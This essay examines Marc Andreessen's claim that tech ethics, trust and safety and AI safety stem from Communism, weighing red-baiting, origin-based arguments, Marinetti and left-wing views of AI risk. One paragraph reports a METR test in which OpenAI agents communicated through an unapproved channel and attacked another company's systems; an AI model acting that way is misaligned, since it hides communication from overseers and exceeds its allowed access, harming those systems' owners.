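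Tech ethics has a Marxist branch. Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied under the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse, has argued for decades that societies should choose the design of technology democratically. Other tech ethicists came to the field from computer science or medical ethics. An engineer who checks a hiring program for racial bias is usually applying anti-discrimination law.

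Trust and safety began as a way to make sales. In the late 1990s the auction site eBay needed people to send money to strangers, so it built a rating system and hired people to investigate fraud. Other companies adopted the name and widened the work to cover child abuse, harassment and, later, misinformation. Netscape, Andreessen's company, had dealt with a similar problem in the mid-1990s by developing encryption that made it safer to send a credit card number online.

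Andreessen objects to later trust and safety work. He joined Facebook's board in 2008 and writes that he saw the social media "trust and safety" wars up close. He accepts that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography, but he thinks that any system of restriction will grow until officials and activists use it to suppress views they dislike. This is a serious concern about government pressure on speech, and it doesn't depend on his claim that critics' ideas derive from Communism.

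Andreessen goes wrong when he extends the claim to AI. By 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was using "alignment" for the problem of making a superintelligence's goals match people's. But he writes that the people worried about extinction spoke of "AI safety" and that "AI alignment" came later, from people worried about hate speech and misinformation.

### AI risk as the left sees it

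Most Communists don't recognise the fear of AI as their own, though one would expect them to if it had come from Communism. The Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation, examined the subject in September 2026, after a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic had put extinction in the headlines. In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, Wittekindt (2026) told the organisation's readers that AI which keeps improving itself "remains an impossibility" with today's technology, and that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a philosophical misconception. The first claim is too confident, since AI already does part of the leading companies' research. Like Andreessen, Wittekindt rejects the fear of extinction, and thinks the real scandal is that a few monopolies have taken humanity's collective knowledge without paying for it.

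They even use the same comparison. In 2025, the South African Marxist site marxist.co.za likened believers in superintelligence to the millenarian sects that awaited Christ's return. It was criticizing people who think AI will solve all our problems and that society need only embrace it, which is a fair description of Andreessen.

Other Marxists take the danger more seriously. *Behind the "A.I. Catastrophe" stampede* (2026), published by the Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site, calls the warning genuine but says that companies and the American government are using it as a pretext for profit and war. CPAML, an Australian Marxist-Leninist party, reviewed a book that calls for a worldwide halt to superintelligence and found the book's predictions less far-fetched given who is building the technology. These Communists are responding to arguments that AI researchers made first, so in these cases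 the influence runs in the opposite direction from the one Andreessen describes.

The American socialist magazine Jacobin has published articles both on AI's threat to humanity's future and on the harm it already does. Garrison Lovely's cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) opens with technologists who are relaxed about machines replacing humanity, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, and suggests that some of the world's richest men may be deciding everyone's fate. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely points out that Andreessen agrees with safety advocates that human-level AI is possible but disagrees with them about what it will do. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic instead treats present damage as reason enough to act, and blames exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and medicine.

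The best-known attack on AI safety from the left traces it to eugenics rather than Communism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The family includes transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per dollar, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Their argument also relies on guilt by ancestry, but the Silicon Valley part of their history is much better documented than a Communist origin. Torres includes effective accelerationism in the same family, which would put Andreessen and the safety researchers in the same intellectual tradition.

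Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the manifesto with one text from DAIR and one from MIRI. They used discourse analysis, a close reading for the assumptions behind a text, to examine each one's vision of the future, its social values, the role it gives science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. They found that each text presents the future as nearly fixed unless its proposals are followed. MIRI expects extinction, DAIR expects deeper inequality, and Andreessen thinks only free markets lead to prosperity. One text per camp is a small sample, but they report that DAIR regards MIRI's alarm as a distraction from real harms, which counts against the claim that existential risk and tech ethics are two names for one campaign.

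### Andreessen and the evidence since 2023

Andreessen's recent public argument is mostly about regulation. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a June 2026 talk, he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.) That month he also attributed many common fears of technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026).

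His firm's summaries of these talks don't mention a Communist origin for AI safety, but summaries omit a lot. The firm also reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's episode on the manifesto in January 2026, which suggests he hasn't withdrawn the claim. He still talks about Marxists in the United States. In January 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that young graduates of elite universities had turned against capitalism in the 2010s and become a kind of radical Marxist. When he mentions Communists in discussing AI, though, he usually means China's. His June 2023 essay named Chinese dominance as the greatest AI risk, and on the Uncapped podcast in 2025 he compared the contest with China to the Cold War with the Soviet Union.

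Other opponents of AI safety now use different labels. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack, including the claims that AI safety belongs to the "woke left" and that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Johnston names Andreessen's firm among the accounts that spread these attacks, but also found critics with no known industry ties, a few of them on the left.

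Researchers can now partly answer Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a test had communicated through an unapproved channel and attacked another company's systems. Although the agents were not alive, the incident counts against the claim that software can't pursue aims its owners never approved. It doesn't show that AI will cause extinction.

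Many AI researchers took the larger danger seriously when Andreessen was calling concern about it a cult. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, the month of the manifesto, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, although most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and nobody has a track record at predicting extinction, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk itself, but it is better evidence that the worry extends beyond a small group in the Bay Area.

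Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also made a respectable case against alarm in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They argued that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its raw capability will. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence, a view close to Andreessen's June 2023 proposal that governments and companies use AI against cyberattacks and disease.

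## The charge of red-baiting and the replies to it

Red-baiting means discrediting people or their views by calling them Communist instead of answering their arguments. American newspapers were using the term by 1927, a few years after the first Red Scare, in which the federal government arrested thousands of suspected radicals and deported hundreds. Americans now associate it mostly with Joseph McCarthy, a senator who claimed in 1950 to have a list of Communists in the State Department. He never proved the claim, and the Senate censured him in 1954. By then, film studios, universities and government offices had dismissed many people over their suspected politics.

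The label "Communist" was sometimes accurate. The Hollywood Ten, film-makers whom the studios blacklisted in 1947, had all belonged to the Communist Party. Soviet telegrams that the American government published in 1995 confirmed that some American officials had spied for Moscow. But a screenwriter's membership in the party doesn't show that his film is wrong about poverty. In the 1960s segregationists put up billboards showing Martin Luther King at a "Communist training school". It was a Tennessee school for labour and civil rights organisers, and the billboards gave no reason to keep segregation.

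Such cases suggest three tests for Andreessen's passage: whether the label is false, whether he uses it in place of an argument, and whether he applies it to people. The second matters most, because a writer can use even a true label to avoid a question, and a false label may only be a mistake about history.

### Who makes the charge

No prominent critic seems to have called the sentence on zombie ideas "red-baiting". *Marc Andreessen: Techno Babble*, by Curtis Poe, a programmer who blogs as Ovid, comes close: "it's the communist bogeyman he's warning us about". At least one other critic also used the word "bogeyman". Poe objects that "no one is arguing for central planning" and that even China's Communist Party has turned to what it calls a socialist market economy. His first claim is slightly too strong, since Trotskyist parties still want a planned economy, though they have very little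 influence on how banks manage risk.

Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Is Wrong About Everything* complains that Andreessen spends "a weird amount of time" on Communists and central planning, but his manifesto mentions Communism only four times in 5,200 words. Gizmodo also predicts that he would scoff at public subsidies as "Communism". He never does so in the manifesto, where he approves of spending on welfare and basic research. Gizmodo makes a better point when it says that the internet came largely from the Pentagon and publicly funded universities. 404 Media treats the anti-Communism as a familiar part of a "mostly tame, libertarian argument" that newly rich founders like to revive.

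Other well-known criticisms would apply even if Andreessen had never mentioned Communism. In the New York Times, Ezra Klein (2023) called the manifesto "reactionary futurism" because it combines contempt for modern society with excitement about the future. Klein agrees that regulators have been too heavy-handed with nuclear power, but points out that Andreessen ignores the rapid progress of solar, wind and batteries, which public policy did much to drive. Farrell reads the manifesto as an "apostolic credo" and writes that its religion, like Marxism, centres on a myth about the world to come. He is describing a resemblance and does not claim that Andreessen took anything from Marx.

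### How the replies hold up

Defenders can fairly say that some of the ideas, such as degrowth, have Marxist sources, and that Andreessen claimed a Communist origin only for "many" of them. For most of the twelve names he lists, though, the Communist label is false or unproven. Even where it is true, he still needs to give a reason to reject the idea.

Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto* says Andreessen doesn't explain why any of the ideas are bad. But he does argue that the Precautionary Principle would have stopped nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and that technology can sustain growth when natural resources run short. His argument about philanthropy also applies to social responsibility. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If so, a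 company that sells something useful has already given society about fifty times what it keeps. This is a good reason to be grateful for inventions, but the argument leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as those who live downwind of a factory. Poe calls this omission the "fatal flaw" of capitalism.

The manifesto offers no argument of this kind against tech ethics or risk management. Andreessen says only that each is a name for a campaign whose ideas come largely from Communism, so the charge of red-baiting is strongest in these two cases.

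The best-known reply is that Andreessen attacks ideas and not people. He says so himself, and he calls no living person a Communist. As far as anyone has shown, the manifesto also hasn't led to anyone losing a job, which makes it much milder than a blacklist. But Andreessen also promises to help the people he calls "captured" out of a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". Cold War anti-Communists had a similar category. In *Masters of Deceit* (1958), FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote about "dupes", well-meaning people who served the Communist cause without knowing it. Calling people dupes is kinder than calling them traitors, but it discredits their reasons just as effectively.

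Andreessen promises these people an explanation and invites everyone to join him. Giving that explanation would answer them, but his record of engaging with critics is mixed. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a rebuttal of his arguments about AI in 2023, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter.

Axios reads the quotation marks around the twelve names charitably, suggesting that Andreessen considers them "fine concepts that the private and public sectors have taken too far". The wording allows this for some of the names, because he introduces them as "varying names" for the campaign, and writers normally put a name in quotation marks when they mention it, whatever they think of the thing itself. But he later attacks the Precautionary Principle and de-growth without quotation marks, and calls the Precautionary Principle "deeply immoral", so for those two he clearly means the concept. The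 charitable reading also weakens his claim that these ideas came from Communism, because if tech ethics is a fine concept that some people misuse, the concept itself can't be what came from Communism.

Another defence is that a manifesto isn't supposed to prove anything. In *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* (2023), the technology policy researcher Neil Chilson argues that a manifesto exists "to sort the sheep from the goats", by rallying believers and provoking opponents into revealing themselves. This fits Andreessen's remark to Pethokoukis that he waits until he reaches a "boiling point" before he writes. The defence is a reasonable excuse for the missing footnotes, but a poor one for a false statement about the past. If Andreessen chose the word "Communism" because it provokes people, he was doing something close to red-baiting.

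Chilson's own defence doesn't depend on the claim that the critics' ideas came from Communism. He blames pessimism on universities that distrust markets, politicians who sell nostalgia, and ethics courses that encourage doubt about capitalism, though he thinks "ethics training is good as far as it goes".

### Who liked the manifesto

Several technology founders and investors praised the manifesto, including Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the investor Steven Sinofsky. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith had a couple of disagreements with it but endorsed it as "exactly the kind of extropian enthusiasm we need" after the gloomy 2010s. Other optimists accepted less of it. *Yes, I am a techno-optimist* agrees that activists greatly exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power, but concludes that the right amount of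 regulation still isn't zero.

In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84% of them. He thought many of the others were exaggerations, and he objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. His count is a useful corrective to reviews that dismiss the whole text, but it gives every statement the same weight, so a writer could score well while being wrong about the few claims that matter most. In *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Daniel Drezner recommends a better method for judging people who present themselves as thought leaders, which is to find out which of their claims are new and then check whether those are true. By that standard, the claim of a six-decade campaign against technology needs much more scrutiny than the praise for markets, which economists have defended for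 centuries.

Some critics share Andreessen's hopes for technology. Fortune (2023) quotes Gary Marcus, who founded two AI companies, as saying "I am a techno-optimist, too," and adding that optimism doesn't require ignoring the risks. Fortune also contrasts Andreessen's manifesto with a talk that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, gave the same week. Ng told people who want to stop AI that they were wrong and that AI was the solution, while the manifesto opens with "We are being lied to." Ng's version is easier to argue with because it treats opponents as wrong rather than dishonest, and people who are wrong may still have reasons that deserve a reply.

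The economist Joshua Gans argues that technology needs pessimists because it improves when someone challenges it. He thinks a society made up only of optimists would probably be one of "technological frustration". Not all the criticism came from the left. The American Mind, a conservative magazine whose views would be hard to trace to Communism, published an essay on the techno-optimist's "false promise".

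### When an idea's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source for chemistry, but the ring is real, and chemists accept it because of independent experimental evidence.

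A belief's origin does matter when it was the only reason to hold the belief. Suppose a town's residents think their bridge is safe only because an inspector certified it, and then learn that he never visited. He would have signed whether or not the bridge was sound, so his certificate is not evidence that it was. The residents have lost their reason for thinking the bridge is safe, but they haven't learned that it is dangerous.

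Degrowth is the fairest of the twelve names to test in this way, since it has the clearest Marxist source. Its advocates argue that rich countries can't cut their emissions and their use of materials fast enough while their economies grow. Anyone can check this against the figures. Many rich countries have cut emissions while growing, and advocates reply that the cuts are too slow. Whether they are right depends on how fast emissions must fall and how fast technology can improve. The politics of André Gorz, the Marxist who first used the word in its present sense, has no bearing on either. The manifesto contains a more relevant objection, that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. This is the right sort of evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter, since total emissions are much higher now that the population has roughly tripled.

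Some advocates of degrowth also believe that capitalism can't survive without growth. If someone believes this only because Marx taught that capital must keep expanding, the belief's origin matters, because refuting Marx's economics would remove their reason for holding it. But the refutation wouldn't prove the belief false. Japan's experience is a more direct objection, since it has stayed capitalist through three decades of very slow growth.

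Andreessen's word "zombie" also implies that the ideas have been tried and failed, and he calls them "disastrous then and now". A record of failure is much better evidence against an idea than its origins. The Soviet record is damning for central planning, but Communist governments never tried degrowth. That record therefore counts against degrowth only if degrowth would need the same kind of planning, which its critics would have to show.

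An idea's age alone is no better an objection to it than its origin. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, Karpf compares reading Andreessen's manifesto to discovering that it is 1993 again. The manifesto does sound like the technology magazines of the 1990s, but some of what those magazines predicted came true.

### Marinetti and the fascist connection

Many of Andreessen's critics use the same sort of argument against him. His list of patron saints includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Futurist poet who published his movement's manifesto in 1909 and co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto ten years later. Vice based its headline on Marinetti's inclusion.

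The link to Marinetti is well documented. Andreessen says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place", and the lines that follow closely track Marinetti's. Marinetti wrote that poetry must be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen writes the same of technology. This is better evidence than Andreessen offers for the Communist origin of any of the twelve names. Vice reports that Marinetti founded a Futurist party that merged with Mussolini's movement. He left the Fascists in 1920 but later returned and supported Mussolini until his own death in 1944.

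It is much harder to conclude from this that Andreessen's ideas are fascist. The lines he borrowed are older than Fascism, and he left out Marinetti's praise of war as "the world's only hygiene". His list of enemies includes statism and authoritarianism, while Mussolini wanted everything inside the state. The Fascist Manifesto of 1919 also called for a minimum wage, an eight-hour day and a heavy tax on capital, none of which Andreessen adopted. Inferring his politics from Marinetti's is guilt by association, and so is Poe's remark that fascists and white supremacists love accelerationism. Vice is also unreliable about the movements involved. It says effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, are behind the AI safety groups that they in fact oppose.

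Critics can still fairly ask why Andreessen called Marinetti a saint without mentioning Fascism. Doing so shows poor judgement or a taste for provocation. Chilson, who admires the manifesto, calls the borrowing an "unforced error", and his reason is more interesting than Vice's. The Futurists wanted to sweep away the past and remake both nature and human nature. Andreessen also claims to hold Thomas Sowell's Constrained Vision, which rejects such projects, and it is hard to believe both. Chilson's objection works because it concerns what the borrowed lines mean and doesn't depend on Marinetti's connection to Mussolini.

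### The argument from Andreessen's interests

Andreessen's firm invests in AI and cryptocurrency companies, which would often make more money under lighter regulation. The legal notice under the manifesto says, in standard but accurate legal language, that in its cryptocurrency investments the firm "is acting in its own financial interest". Bhalla and Robinson argue in *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) that techno-optimism "simply justifies elite power". Chilson quotes Robinson's broader claim that optimism "has always been a tool used by the powerful". "Always" can't be right, since trade unionists and revolutionaries have also promised people a better future.

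A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, as when drug companies say that their vaccines work. But a financial interest does matter when someone asks to be believed without evidence, as Andreessen often does in the manifesto. His evidence for the demoralization campaign includes complaints from founders he works with. They may well be telling the truth about how they feel, but he has invested in many of them, so he is not a neutral judge of whether their critics are unfair.

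Axios instead objects that Andreessen seems to benefit from what he condemns. His firm has a written code of ethics, and in October 2023 he sat on the board of Meta, which employed a large trust and safety workforce. The code is weak evidence, because American law requires registered investment advisers to have one, and such codes mainly deal with conflicts of interest and employees' personal trading. The seat at Meta is better evidence, because a director has some responsibility for how the company is run. But a director can think that his own company removes too much content. At most, the seat is evidence that he objects to how people practise trust and safety, not to the idea itself, which is also how Axios reads his quotation marks.

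Andreessen can't easily complain when critics bring up his money, since he brought up the salaries of AI's critics in his "Baptists and Bootleggers" argument. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's evidence carefully, whether that interest is a critic's salary or Andreessen's investments.
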